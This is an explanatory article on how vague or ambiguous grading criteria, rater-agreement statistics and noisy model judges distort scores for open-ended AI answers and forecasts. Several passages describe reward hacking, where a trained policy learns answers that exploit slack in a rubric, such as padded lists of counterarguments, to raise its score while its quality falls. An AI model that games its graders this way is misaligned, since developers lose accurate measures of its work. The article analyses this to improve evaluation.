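# How ambiguous resolution criteria undermine the grading of open-ended AI claims and predictions

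## How open-ended claims are graded and how agreement between graders is measured

An open-ended claim is an answer or prediction in ordinary language that nobody can grade by matching it against a fixed answer key. Examples include a chatbot's advice on a tenancy dispute and a forecast that some technology will be in "regular" use by a given year. To grade such a claim, someone writes criteria, and a person or language model applies them. If the criteria allow more than one reading, two careful graders can give the same claim different grades without either making a mistake.

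Resolution criteria are the written rules that decide whether a prediction came true. A rubric is a list of criteria, often weighted, for scoring a free-form answer. A grader is any person or model that applies criteria to an answer or prediction. A language model in that role is a model judge, also called an "LLM judge" (short for large language model) or a "verifier". Developers first used model judges to test other models cheaply and at scale. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026), a taxonomy of epistemic risks from language models, reports that the practice has since spread, and that people now propose using model judges to referee scientific papers, mark student assignments, moderate hate speech and assess job applications.

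### From claim to score

OpenAI has proposed a method for grading ChatGPT's replies for political bias, which *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* uses as an illustration. A model judge receives a detailed rubric and a reply to a question such as whether a city should raise its minimum wage. It flags faults such as personal political expression (the model offers a political opinion as its own), asymmetric coverage (one side gets fuller treatment than the other) and invalidating the user's viewpoint, then gives the reply a bias score. Developers can average such scores over many questions to compare different models or successive versions of the same model.

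Grading a forecast works similarly, except that the grader has to wait. In 2016 two people made a bet about cultured meat, which is meat grown from animal cells. They bet on whether, by the end of 2021, a restaurant would regularly sell an item made mainly of a cultured animal product at a menu price under $100. A forecaster might have given this a 30% chance. When the date arrives, a grader compares the wording with what restaurants have been doing and decides yes or no. The forecaster then receives a Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where yes counts as 1 and no as 0. Lower scores are better. A verdict of no gives (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09, and yes gives (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49.

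The real bet ran into trouble over its wording. A company's test kitchen that served cultured meat, at first for free, might have met the terms, but it was unclear whether a free meal counted as a sale, how often was "regularly", and whether "by the end of 2021" meant that the selling had to be going on at that date or could have happened during any earlier period. The two sides ended up with an arbiter, who had to make the terms more precise before ruling. A forecasting platform in the same position can also annul the question, which means cancelling it because the criteria give no usable answer, so that nobody's forecast counts. The imaginary forecaster's 30% could therefore earn a good score, a bad score or none, depending on how someone else interprets "regularly".

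In *Edge Master Class 2015*, the psychologist Tetlock (2015) explained that the forecasting tournament his Good Judgment Project won used Brier scoring because it gives forecasters a reason to report the probability they really hold. Anyone who inflates or deflates it for show can expect a worse score. When a question is unclear, the same incentive leads forecasters to predict how the arbiter will rule instead of whether the event will happen.

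Grades determine where models rank on leaderboards. Tournament organisers use them to decide which forecasters to rely on. The Good Judgment Project, for example, gave more weight to the forecasters with the best records when it combined everyone's probabilities into one. Developers also use grades to train models. A developer has a model write many answers, grades each one, and adjusts the model so that answers with high grades become more likely. The grade is called the reward, and the model being trained is called the policy. Human graders are too slow to mark every answer, so developers often build a reward model, a separate model that learns from human or AI preferences how to score answers during training.

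Flawed criteria probably do more damage in training than on a leaderboard, because training pushes the policy toward whatever earns the reward. Slack is the set of answers that pass the criteria, as written or as applied, but don't serve their purpose. If the bias rubric above checked only that both sides got equal space, the slack would include a reply that gave one side four strong arguments and the other four weak ones of the same length. A policy that learns to write such replies is reward hacking, because it raises the measured reward while moving away from what the designers wanted the reward to measure.

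### Ambiguous, vague and incomplete criteria

An ambiguous criterion has two or more distinct readings that can give different grades. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which graders decide whether the line "William is such a Cheesehead!" is derogatory to some person or group. An American grader may know "Cheesehead" as a fond name for a fan of the Green Bay Packers football team, and answer no. A Dutch grader may know it as a slur from the Second World War, and answer yes. Both have applied the criterion properly, because it doesn't specify whose understanding of the word counts.

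A vague criterion has one reading but no clear line between passing and failing. For example, "asymmetric coverage" in OpenAI's bias rubric is easy to understand, but it is unclear whether a reply is asymmetric if it spends 60 words on one side and 50 on the other, or 80 and 50. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* points out that a detailed rubric can deal with ambiguity and still contain concepts with fuzzy boundaries.

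Incomplete criteria leave out something that matters to the purpose of the grade. Guerdan and colleagues imagine an instruction to label a comment derogatory if it contains any word from a fixed dictionary of derogatory terms. Attentive graders would all agree on the labels. But if the dictionary is poor, they won't label a cruel comment in polite words as derogatory, and the labels will barely measure how derogatory the comments are.

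The three faults often occur together, as they did in the cultured-meat bet. "By the end of 2021" was ambiguous, "regularly" was vague, and the wording was incomplete because it didn't cover free tastings. It helps to distinguish them because each needs a different fix. An author fixes ambiguity by choosing one reading, vagueness by setting a threshold or giving examples on both sides of it, and incompleteness by adding what is missing. Fixing one can leave the others in place. For example, if the bettors had defined "regularly" as five days a week, they would still have been arguing about the date.

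Ambiguity and vagueness can both produce rating indeterminacy, where more than one grade for the same item is reasonable under the criteria. Guerdan and colleagues call this task indeterminacy and build a formal model on it. They argue against discarding such items because much of the work on safety and harm deals with judgments many people regard as inherently subjective. Discarding every indeterminate item may therefore leave little to test.

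### Other reasons graders disagree

Some disagreement comes from grader error rather than the wording, because graders get tired, skim, and click the wrong box. Guerdan and colleagues separate this kind of error from the way the task is specified, since a spread of grades can reflect real information about the item, error, or both. One rough check is to give the same grader the same item a few weeks later. Graders tend not to repeat a slip, but they usually give the same grade again if they have settled on a particular reading.

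People can also replace a clearly worded question with one they care about more. Tetlock describes a tournament question on whether French or Swiss medical teams would find polonium in the remains of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat. Some forecasters with strong views instead considered whether Israel had killed him, and answered no. The teams did find polonium, which could have got there in several ways. There is no reason to think graders are immune to the same mistake.

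Graders can also disagree because one of them lacks evidence. If an answer cites a court case, a grader who looks it up may find that the case does not exist, while a grader without the time or database access to check passes the answer. They agree on what the criterion means and would give the same grade if they had the same facts.

A real difference of values is the hardest cause of disagreement to isolate. Two graders may read "harmful" the same way and have the same information, yet weigh the harm differently. Guerdan and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people from different cultural or demographic backgrounds often gave different ratings for toxicity, hate speech and stereotyping. They object to modeling these differences group by group without examining what causes them, because ambiguous or vague instructions may be partly responsible. This seems right, since graders' values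 have little effect on whether they judge that a text "contains a word from the attached list" but can strongly affect whether they judge that it "is demeaning". Tighter wording, however, moves the value judgment from the graders to whoever writes the criteria, which may not be an improvement.

### The clairvoyance test

To check whether wording is at fault, decision analysts use the clairvoyance test, or clarity test, which Ronald Howard set out in *Decision Analysis* (1988). The test involves an imaginary clairvoyant who knows the future and can consult every future newspaper, every instrument reading and any other quantity that anyone could determine. An event or variable is well defined if the clairvoyant could say whether the event happened, or give the variable's value, without first asking what the question means. In later teaching, Howard added that the clairvoyant has perfect knowledge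 of events and measurable quantities but no judgment.

The clairvoyant test rules out the other causes of disagreement. A clairvoyant makes no mistakes and lacks no evidence, so any question they still have to ask must come from the criteria. The cultured-meat bet fails the test because a clairvoyant who knew every menu, customer and receipt through the end of 2021 would still have to ask what counts as regular. An AI answer usually has no future event to wait for, but the test can still be applied by asking whether someone who knew every relevant fact could grade the answer without asking what a criterion means. They could grade "cites a court case that exists" but not "covers both sides fairly", because the test restricts the use of judgment. Criteria that rest on values fail along with badly worded ones, so a failure shows that something needs settling but not whether better wording would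 settle it.

Tetlock uses the clairvoyance test as the standard of rigor for tournament questions, which must resolve within a set time and leave no real room for debate. This rigor trades off against relevance. Policymakers want to know about the stability of the Eurozone or Vladimir Putin's intentions, but neither can be a tournament question. Forecasters can be asked about the yield on Spanish bonds instead, though a finance minister learns rather little from that alone. Tetlock prefers to write clusters of small, resolvable questions that together bear on a large one. For Chinese aggressiveness, a cluster might cover clashes with Japan around contested islands, fishing rights in the South China Sea and the size of the defense budget. Margaret Levi, who was in the audience, objected that a country might do any one of these for local reasons, so the answers need not add up to "more aggressive".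 Tetlock granted that and claimed only that the answers should sway a debate. People who write rubrics for AI answers face much the same trade-off when they break "a good answer" into twenty items that a grader can tick.

The economist Drazen Prelec, who worked with the project in its third and fourth years, proposed another way around the problem, which was to ask forecasters whether a panel of experts on Russia would believe, at the end of 2016, that the country had become more aggressive than it was in 2015. The question passes the clairvoyance test even though nobody defines "more aggressive", because a clairvoyant would know how the panel was going to vote. But the panel members must each decide what the phrase means, so whether the outcome is meaningful depends on whether another panel would have voted the same way.

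### Measuring agreement beyond chance

To measure agreement, researchers usually have two or more graders mark the same items separately and compare the results. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items on which they gave the same grade. It is a poor guide by itself, because graders would match on some items even if they marked at random, and how many depends on the scale and the mix of grades. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008), a survey of these measures, shows that two people who choose at random between two labels will match half the time, and with three labels a third of the time. If both assign one of two labels to 95% of items at random, they will match on 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5% of them, so a reported agreement of 90% would be slightly worse than chance.

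Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It measures agreement between two graders beyond what their overall rates of each grade would produce by chance:

kappa = (po − pe) / (1 − pe)

Here po is the observed agreement, the share of items on which the two graders gave the same grade. The symbol pe stands for the expected agreement, the share on which they would match if each kept to their own rate of passes and fails but handed the grades out without regard to the answers. For pass/fail grading, multiply the two graders' pass rates, multiply their fail rates, and add the two products. The numerator of kappa is then the agreement beyond chance that the graders achieved, and the denominator is the most they could have achieved. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance agreement gives 0, and graders who match less often than chance get a negative value. (None of this assumes that real graders guess. Chance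 is only a baseline.)

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead. It comes from content analysis, the branch of communication research in which trained readers sort texts into categories, and Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as

alpha = 1 − Do / De

where Do is the observed disagreement among the grades given to the same items and De is the disagreement one would expect if the grades had nothing to do with the items. For pass/fail grades, Do is the share of pairs of grades on the same item that differ. De is the share of pairs that would differ if someone threw all the grades from all the graders into one pool and drew them out two at a time. Perfect agreement makes Do zero and alpha 1. When Do equals De, alpha is 0.

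When two graders each mark every item pass or fail, alpha is 1 − (n − 1) × d / (a × b), where n is the total number of grades (two per item), d is the number of items on which the graders differ, a is the number of passes and b is the number of fails. In Krippendorff's example, two observers mark ten items 0 or 1 and agree on six. Their twenty marks include fourteen 0s and six 1s, so alpha is 1 − 19 × 4 / (14 × 6), or 0.095. Although the observers agree on 60% of the items, this is barely better than chance.

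### Equal raw agreement, unequal reliability

For example, two people might each grade two batches of 100 AI answers as pass or fail and agree on 85 answers in each batch.

| | Mostly passes | Even mix |
|---|---|---|
| Both graders pass | 80 | 43 |
| Both graders fail | 5 | 42 |
| Only grader A passes | 10 | 8 |
| Only grader B passes | 5 | 7 |
| Raw agreement (po) | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Expected agreement (pe) | 0.78 | 0.50 |
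| Cohen's kappa | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Observed disagreement (Do) | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Expected disagreement (De) | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.32 | 0.70 |

In the mostly-passes batch, A passes 90 answers and B passes 85. Expected agreement is therefore 0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.78, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78), or about 0.32. The pool of 200 grades contains 175 passes and 25 fails, so alpha is 1 − 199 × 15 / (175 × 25), also about 0.32. In the even batch, A passes 51 and B passes 50. Expected agreement falls to 0.51 × 0.50 + 0.49 × 0.50 = 0.50, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70. The pool contains 101 passes and 99 fails, so alpha is 1 − 199 × 15 / (101 × 99), also about 0.70.

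The coefficients differ because 85% agreement is easier to reach in the mostly-passes batch than in the even one. In the mostly-passes batch, a third grader who passed every answer without reading it would agree with A on 90 of the 100 answers, more than B did after reading them, yet kappa between A and this grader would be exactly 0. In the even batch, the same grader would agree with A on only 51 answers.

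Artstein and Poesio show algebraically that when one grade is rare, kappa and alpha are close to the share of items one grader puts in the rare category that the other grader puts there too. In the mostly-passes batch, A fails 10 answers and B fails 15, and 5 of those answers are the same. These 5 count once for each grader, so 10 of the 25 failing grades match, or 40%. A small term that the approximation drops accounts for most of the difference between 40% and 0.32. In the even batch, the share is 84 out of 99.

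Some statisticians consider it a paradox that coefficients can be low when raw agreement is high, and they have a point. If 95% of items truly belong in one category, even graders who label at random in that proportion will mostly be right, so a low kappa does not mean that most of the labels are wrong. Artstein and Poesio defend the low coefficient because reliability means being able to tell the categories apart, and where one category dominates, indiscriminate grading also produces high agreement. Which view is more useful depends on the purpose of the grades. If a developer wants to use failing grades to find dangerous answers, the low kappa in the mostly-passes batch matters because the two graders hardly agree on which answers those are. If the developer only wants the overall pass rate, the graders' figures of 90% and 85% may be close enough, though not for ranking models that are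 three points apart on a leaderboard.

Kappa and alpha coincide in both batches because A and B pass answers at nearly the same rate. They differ when one grader is more lenient. Suppose two graders both pass 40 answers, both fail 30, and disagree on 30. If the disagreements split evenly, 15 each way, kappa is 0.39 and alpha is 0.40. If the lenient grader passes all 30 and the strict one fails them, kappa rises to 0.44 and alpha stays the same. Kappa rises because its pe is calculated from each grader's own pass rate, and pe falls when those rates differ. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, criticize kappa for this, arguing that systematic disagreement is evidence of unreliable data and should not raise the coefficient.

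Artstein and Poesio are less troubled that kappa gives some credit to graders who agree despite different biases. They compare two stock analysts, one an optimist and the other a pessimist, who will agree less often than two like-minded analysts but whose advice deserves more trust when both say "buy". They still recommend alpha, or a closely related coefficient, for judging whether a grading procedure would give the same results with other graders, and they add that the difference is usually small in practice. The difference may be larger when criteria are unclear, because a grader who reads a sentence strictly and one who reads it loosely will repeatedly disagree in the same direction.

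### Ordered scales and missing grades

Many rubrics ask for a score from 1 to 5, and a 4 against a 5 is a milder disagreement than a 1 against a 5. Ordinary kappa counts them the same. (Cohen later published a weighted version, for two graders.) Alpha deals with the matter by giving every pair of possible grades a distance and weighting each disagreement by it. In full,

Do = (1/n) × the sum of o(c,k) × d(c,k)

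De = (1/(n(n − 1))) × the sum of n(c) × n(k) × d(c,k)

with both sums running over all ordered pairs of possible grades c and k. In these formulas n is the number of grades that have at least one partner on the same item, and n(c) and n(k) are the numbers of times graders used c and k. The count o(c,k) is how often c and k occur together on an item, with every pair entered both ways round. The distance d(c,k) is always 0 when the two grades are identical. For unordered categories it is 1 for any mismatch. For an interval scale, where the steps are equal, it is the squared difference, so that a 1 against a 4 weighs nine times as much as a 1 against a 2. For ranks it depends on how many grades the graders actually gave between the two ranks in question, which means that an unused step on the scale adds nothing.

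The choice of distance can change alpha a lot. Hayes and Krippendorff had five observers read 40 newspaper articles about a political race and rate how each portrayed the challenger, from sure loser (0) to likely winner (3). Treating the ratings as ranks gave an alpha of 0.76. Treating them as unordered categories gave 0.48, because most of the disagreements were between neighbouring ranks. In a smaller dataset that Krippendorff uses for teaching, alpha is 0.743 for categories, 0.815 for ranks and 0.849 for an interval scale, so a team could clear 0.8 through its choice of distance alone. Artstein and Poesio warn that this freedom makes values harder to interpret, and an alpha reported without its scale is of little use.

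Some grades are also missing, because graders skip items or because a project assigns only some of its graders to each item. Alpha can still be calculated because it uses pairs of grades from the same item. An item with three grades contains six ordered pairs, each with a weight of one half, so it contributes three in all, one for each grade. An item with four grades contains twelve pairs, each with a weight of one third, and contributes four. An item with a single grade has no pairs and is left out. Krippendorff's teaching data have four observers and twelve items, with seven of the 48 possible grades missing. One of the remaining 41 is the only grade on its item, so n is 40. In the newspaper study, the observers supplied 159 of 200 possible ratings. The calculation doesn't account for why grades are missing, so if graders skip the answers they find hard to judge, alpha will overstate how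 reliable the criteria are.

### What counts as enough agreement

Researchers tend to treat an alpha or kappa of 0.8 or more as reliable, accept values from 0.667 to 0.8 for tentative conclusions, and reject anything lower. Artstein and Poesio trace this convention to a 1980 textbook by Krippendorff and note that the original remarks about the lower boundary were "highly tentative and cautious". Jean Carletta introduced the convention to computational linguists in an influential 1996 paper. By 2004 Krippendorff was calling even 0.8 "a pretty low standard", and Kimberly Neuendorf found in a 2002 textbook that only values of 0.9 and above would satisfy everybody.

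Medical researchers more often use bands that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977, where 0.2 to 0.4 is "fair", 0.4 to 0.6 "moderate" and 0.6 to 0.8 "substantial". By these bands, the mostly-passes batch above shows fair agreement and the even batch substantial agreement. By Krippendorff's cutoffs, the first is useless and the second barely usable. Neither set of cutoffs comes from an experiment that relates alpha to the number of wrong conclusions people draw from the data. Landis and Koch based their bands only on their own opinion, and Artstein and Poesio, after reviewing a decade of practice, call the choice of an adequate level "little more than a black art". A sensible minimum would depend on how much harm a mistake could do, so it could be lower for grades that decide which chatbot gets a badge than for grades that decide whether a model is safe to release.

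Beating chance is not enough, because a coefficient can be significantly above zero even when graders disagree on a third of the items. It also matters how far the true value might fall short of the chosen minimum, which can only be estimated from a sample of items. Hayes and Krippendorff estimate this by bootstrapping, in which a computer draws thousands of random resamples from the observed pairs of grades and calculates alpha for each. For the newspaper ratings, alpha was 0.76, with a 95% interval from 0.71 to 0.81. The chance that the true value was below 0.7 was about 1%, and the chance that it was below 0.8 was about 95%. The ratings therefore very likely meet a minimum of 0.7 but fall short of 0.8.

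### Why high agreement does not make the grades right

Graders who meet every agreement threshold may still all be wrong. As Artstein and Poesio put it, two witnesses can share a prejudice and give matching accounts of something that did not happen. The dictionary of derogatory words is the extreme case. Any two attentive graders who used it would reach an alpha of 1, but their labels would be only as good as the dictionary.

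High agreement between graders may not show that the criteria are clear. Krippendorff's rules for a proper test, which Artstein and Poesio summarise, require written instructions fixed in advance, at least three graders chosen by a stated rule, and independent work. Research teams often break these rules. They add instructions as odd cases come up, let graders discuss hard items and settle them by vote, or use long-standing colleagues, who may agree because they know the study's aims rather than because they follow the instructions. Such colleagues can also share a misreading, so an ambiguous sentence seems clear until someone outside the group reads it. Model judges raise a similar problem. Running one judge twice on the same answers measures its stability, meaning whether it gives the same grades each time, but does not show that a different judge, or a person, would read the rubric the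 same way.

In a guide for users of the text-analysis program ATLAS.ti, Krippendorff ranks agreement between different graders as stronger evidence of reliability than one grader's consistency over time, but weaker than accuracy, which means correspondence with a trusted standard. Researchers mostly settle for agreement because a trusted standard is rarely available, and where one exists there is little need to grade. Open-ended AI answers also lack such a standard, so they are graded with a rubric instead of an answer key.

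A coefficient also doesn't show what kind of disagreement remains, which matters when the grades are used for training. Artstein and Poesio describe simulations by Dennis Reidsma and Jean Carletta, published in 2008, in which a learning algorithm trained on labels from imperfect graders. The algorithm could learn well even from very noisy labels if the disagreements were random, but it had trouble generalising even from labels with high agreement if the disagreements followed a pattern, because it could learn the pattern too. Alpha can be identical for the random errors of a tired grader and the patterned errors of a grader who reads an ambiguous criterion the same way every time.

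## What unclear criteria do to scores in theory

Random grading errors shrink the difference between a good model's score and a bad one's but, on average, leave them in the right order. Systematic errors can reverse the order, and anyone who uses the scores to select or train models will also favor models that benefit from the errors.

### Random flips shrink the gap between models

Suppose a grader marks answers pass or fail and, for a share e of them chosen at random, gives the opposite of the right grade. An answer that deserves a pass gets one with probability 1 − e, and an answer that deserves a fail gets a pass with probability e. If a share t of a model's answers deserve to pass, its expected pass rate is

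t(1 − e) + (1 − t)e = e + (1 − 2e)t

The standalone e term is the same for every model, so it cancels when two models are compared. If their true pass rates differ by D, their expected scores differ by (1 − 2e)D. With e = 0.1, true pass rates of 70% and 65% become expected scores of 66% and 62%, so a five-point gap shrinks to four. With e = 0.5, the grader's verdicts are no better than coin tosses, and the expected gap disappears.

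A smaller gap takes more items to detect. The number needed is proportional to the variance of the grades divided by the square of the gap, so if the variance stays the same, shrinking the gap to 0.8 of its size multiplies the number by 1/0.8², or about 1.56. The variance stays roughly the same for pass rates near 50%. Elsewhere, the flips push pass rates toward 50%, where pass/fail grades vary most, so the multiple is larger. For the models at 70% and 65%, it is 1.64. A test at the usual 5% significance and 80% power would need about 1,370 answers from each model with perfect grades and about 2,260 with these noisy ones.

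Leaderboards usually give both models the same questions, which helps because only the questions where their grades differ affect the comparison. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives the variance per question as q − D², where q is the share of questions on which the grades differ. Random flips remove much of this advantage by making grades differ on questions where they would have matched. If the models truly differ on 15% of questions, independent flips at e = 0.1 raise that share to about 28%, and the test needs 2.9 times as many questions. The figure of 1.56 is therefore closer to a minimum than to a typical value.

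Some noise of this kind comes from the judge alone. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that when model judges repeated identical judgments at a temperature of 1 (a setting that makes their output fairly random), 13.6% of verdicts flipped on average. If every flip were an error and the errors were spread evenly across questions, a five-point gap in scores would shrink to 3.6 points, but the flips were uneven. About 28% of the questions had high flip rates, and for these a benchmark would need 15 or more repeated judgments to get the judge's usual verdict 90% of the time. Repeating judgments reduces this noise but can't correct an error the judge makes every time.

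### When the errors depend on the model

Real judges seldom make both kinds of mistake equally often. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use two rates: q1, the share of good answers that the judge passes, and q0, the share of bad answers that it fails. The expected score is then

(q0 + q1 − 1)t + (1 − q0)

Setting both rates to 1 − e gives the random-flip formula again. A lenient judge that passes 30% of bad answers and fails 10% of good ones will overstate any true pass rate below 75% and understate any above it. It will still rank models correctly on average if the same two rates apply to all of them.

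Unclear criteria make that condition hard to meet. Suppose a rubric asks for a "thorough" answer and the grader takes length as a sign of thoroughness. 70% of model A's answers are good, compared with 65% of model B's, and the grader fails 10% of the good answers from each. It passes 10% of A's bad answers, which are short, and 30% of B's, which are long. A's expected score is 0.70 × 0.9 + 0.30 × 0.1 = 66%, while B's is 0.65 × 0.9 + 0.35 × 0.3 = 69%. The worse model scores three points higher, and grading more answers will only make that lead look more certain.

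*Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) proves a related theorem about classifiers, models that sort items into categories, when the answer key contains mistakes. The classifier that scores best on the faulty key is guaranteed to be the best on a correct one, whatever the classifiers and the data, if, and only if, the mistakes affect every item and every category at the same rate and the right label remains the most likely one. Other mistakes can make a worse classifier score best, though they don't always. In one example, where the mistakes changed 42% of labels to a particular wrong one, the decision tree that scored best on the faulty key was 18% less accurate than the best tree available. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) compared original and corrected labels in two standard image-recognition test sets, and found that where ordinary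 labelling errors are common, a developer who relies on the original labels is more likely to choose a model that isn't the best.

A model judge can rank two models in the wrong order. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, graded biology answers by two smaller models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The questions came from a benchmark with an answer key, so the true accuracies were known. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate, but the raw grades put it 12.7 points behind under one judge and 11.5 points behind under the other, with confidence intervals that excluded a tie. Both judges were much worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones when grading Gemma 3, with q0 + q1 − 1 at 0.09 and 0.18, against 0.38 and 0.53 for Qwen. Since the questions had definite answers, the errors probably came from gaps in the judges'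 biology knowledge rather than from unclear criteria. But a loosely worded criterion would distort the ranking in the same way if one of its readings happened to suit one model's style.

If the two rates are known, the formula can be run backwards to estimate the true pass rate from the observed one, p:

t = (p + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1)

The correction magnifies the sampling error because it divides by a number below 1. At e = 0.1, the variance grows by a factor of 1/0.8², the same 1.56 as before. Estimating the rates also requires answers that people have graded. With the lenient judge above and an observed pass rate of 30%, Lee and colleagues calculate that an interval narrower than ten points takes about 200 human-graded answers, even if the judge grades an unlimited number. *Noisy but Valid* (2026), which studies tests for certifying that a model is safe, finds that when the judge's quality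 is below a certain threshold, the noise in its grades outweighs the benefit of having so many of them.

Estimating the rates on one model's answers and applying them to another's requires less human grading, but it can increase the error. When Fiedler did this in biology, Gemma 3's false deficit grew to 33.0 points under one judge and 21.8 under the other. A different method, which used human grades for each model's own answers, correctly put Gemma 3 ahead, but by 13 to 15 points instead of 4.8.

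All these corrections assume that every answer has a right grade. Lee and colleagues make this explicit by assuming that human graders either agree or settle their differences by a fixed protocol. If a criterion has two readings, the judge's error rates depend on which reading the humans used, and a correction can only make the scores match that reading.

### Forcing a choice between two reasonable grades

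*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption of a single right grade. In its model, a grader first decides which grades are reasonable, called the response set, and then picks one of them because the form accepts only one. For a yes/no question such as "Does this reply give asymmetric coverage?", the response set can be yes alone, no alone, or both.

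For any given reply, let θ (theta) be the list of shares of graders who hold each response set, and let O be the shares who end up ticking yes and no. A table of probabilities, F, connects them, so that O = Fθ. Graders who find only one answer reasonable will tick it. Of those who find both reasonable, a share f tick yes and the rest tick no. Written out,

O(yes) = θ(yes only) + f × θ(both)

O(no) = θ(no only) + (1 − f) × θ(both)

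With f at one half, three quite different groups of graders produce identical results:

| Graders | Yes only | No only | Both | Tick yes | Find yes reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split into two camps | 50% | 50% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Partly undecided | 30% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 70% |
| All undecided | 0% | 0% | 100% | 50% | 100% |

The forms can't show whether a group's members disagree or all agree that the question has two good answers. The three shares in θ must add up to 100%, which leaves two unknowns, but the ticks provide only one number, the share of yes. Infinitely many values of θ fit that number even when f is known, and f is usually unknown too.

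Guerdan and colleagues prove that θ can be recovered from O only when the form offers exactly one option for each possible response set. Here that means adding a "maybe" option and telling graders to use it whenever yes and no are both reasonable. The grades then show the ambiguity, though the wording of the criterion may be no clearer. The full model also includes a table E for grader errors, such as overlooking a reasonable reading, so the equation becomes O = F(Eθ). The model assumes that all graders who must choose between reasonable answers to a given item do so with the same probabilities, which Guerdan and colleagues acknowledge may be untrue.

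The lost information matters when a developer chooses a model judge by how well it matches human grades. Suppose the question is whether a reply is asymmetric, and 20% of people find only yes reasonable, 40% only no, and 40% both. If those who find both reasonable tick yes one time in five, 28% of people tick yes. Judge 1, run many times on the same question, has the same three shares but ticks yes four times in five when it treats both answers as reasonable, so it ticks yes 52% of the time. Judge 2 treats only one answer as reasonable in each run and ticks yes 28% of the time. The developer chooses judge 2 because its rate matches the human rate perfectly. But suppose the developer wants to block any reply that at least half of graders could reasonably call asymmetric. That share is 60% for people and for judge 1, so the reply should be blocked, but it is 28% for judge 2, which lets the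 reply through.

To find out how often this happens, Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial models as candidate judges on 11 rating tasks, which covered properties such as toxicity, factual consistency and relevance. They asked each judge for a single grade (a forced choice) and, separately, for every grade it found reasonable (a response set), sampling ten times per item. They then chose the best judge by several measures of agreement with human grades, including kappa and alpha, and tested how well it decided which outputs to block and estimated what share of outputs have a property. Judges chosen with forced choices performed as much as 31% worse than those chosen with response sets.

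Judges differed in which grade they gave when more than one was acceptable. When a judge graded a summary's fluency negatively, the estimated chance that it would also have accepted the positive grade ranged from 0.10 to 0.53 across judges. Selecting a judge for this task by one standard measure led to GPT-3.5 Turbo, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the least biased estimates. That choice added 28 percentage points to the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries. Selecting by kappa did lead to the right judge for deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

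The 31% figure is a worst case and rests partly on assumption. The researchers measured the judges' response sets but not the human ones, because the existing datasets contained only people's forced choices. They instead tried a range of values for how people break ties, based on their estimates for the judges. When they assumed that a forced choice rarely hid a second reasonable grade, measures that compared the full spread of human and judge grades did nearly as well as response sets. The gap widened once the assumed chance of a hidden second grade passed 0.2 or 0.3. Collecting both forced choices and response sets for about 100 items recovered most of the benefit, so a developer could check its own task with a fairly small number of ratings.

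### Picking the highest score

Developers also act on scores. The simplest way is best-of-n, which *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) defines as drawing n answers from a model and returning the one with the highest score.

Suppose 16 answers all deserve 70 out of 100, and the grader's scores contain random errors with a standard deviation of 5 points. Each score is 70 plus an error, so the highest-scoring answer is the one with the largest error in its favor. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives the average overstatement as the standard deviation of the errors multiplied by the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. That maximum is about 1.03 for four draws and 1.77 for 16. The top score will therefore average about 75 among four answers and 79 among 16, though every answer deserves 70.

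Answers usually differ in quality as well, and then selection does some good. Arbuzov's general formula for the overstatement is

√(V(1 − λ)) × m

where V is the variance of the errors, m is the expected maximum and λ (lambda) is the share of the variance in scores that comes from true quality. If true quality also has a standard deviation of 5 points, λ is one half. The best of 16 will score about 12.5 points above the average answer, of which 6.3 are real and 6.3 are error.

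Hu and Tang measured this effect in systems that repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it scores better on a small set of questions. The final score overstated accuracy on 600 fresh questions by 13 to 20 points when the set had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. These tasks had answer keys, so the overstatement came from small samples, not from unclear criteria, and adding questions was enough to reduce it.

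In a simple model where the score equals true quality plus independent noise, the noise makes selection less effective but never harmful. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a 2022 study of what happens when developers optimize heavily against a reward model, shows that selection pressure in this case divides between quality and noise in proportion to their variances, and concludes that true quality should keep rising with the score. In its experiments true quality did not keep rising, so something other than independent noise must have affected the results.

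Slack in the criteria could have that effect, because its errors favor a particular kind of answer. For example, a rubric might reward "addressing counterarguments", and a grader might accept a bare list of them. Suppose ordinary answers deserve 70 and score 70, while two in a hundred are padded with such a list and score 85 when they deserve 55. Even with no random error, best-of-n picks a padded answer whenever the sample includes one.

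| Answers drawn | Chance of a padded answer | Average score of winner | Average true quality of winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 70.3 | 69.7 |
| 16 | 28% | 74.1 | 65.9 |
| 100 | 87% | 83.0 | 57.0 |

The score rises as the quality falls. A developer who checked a few dozen single answers by hand might never see a padded one and would conclude that the rubric worked. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* makes the general point that best-of-n can find a rare exploit only if the model already produces it sometimes, and how easily it does so depends on how common the exploit is and how many answers are drawn. Training a policy on the scores can also make padded answers more common, and policies do learn such exploits.

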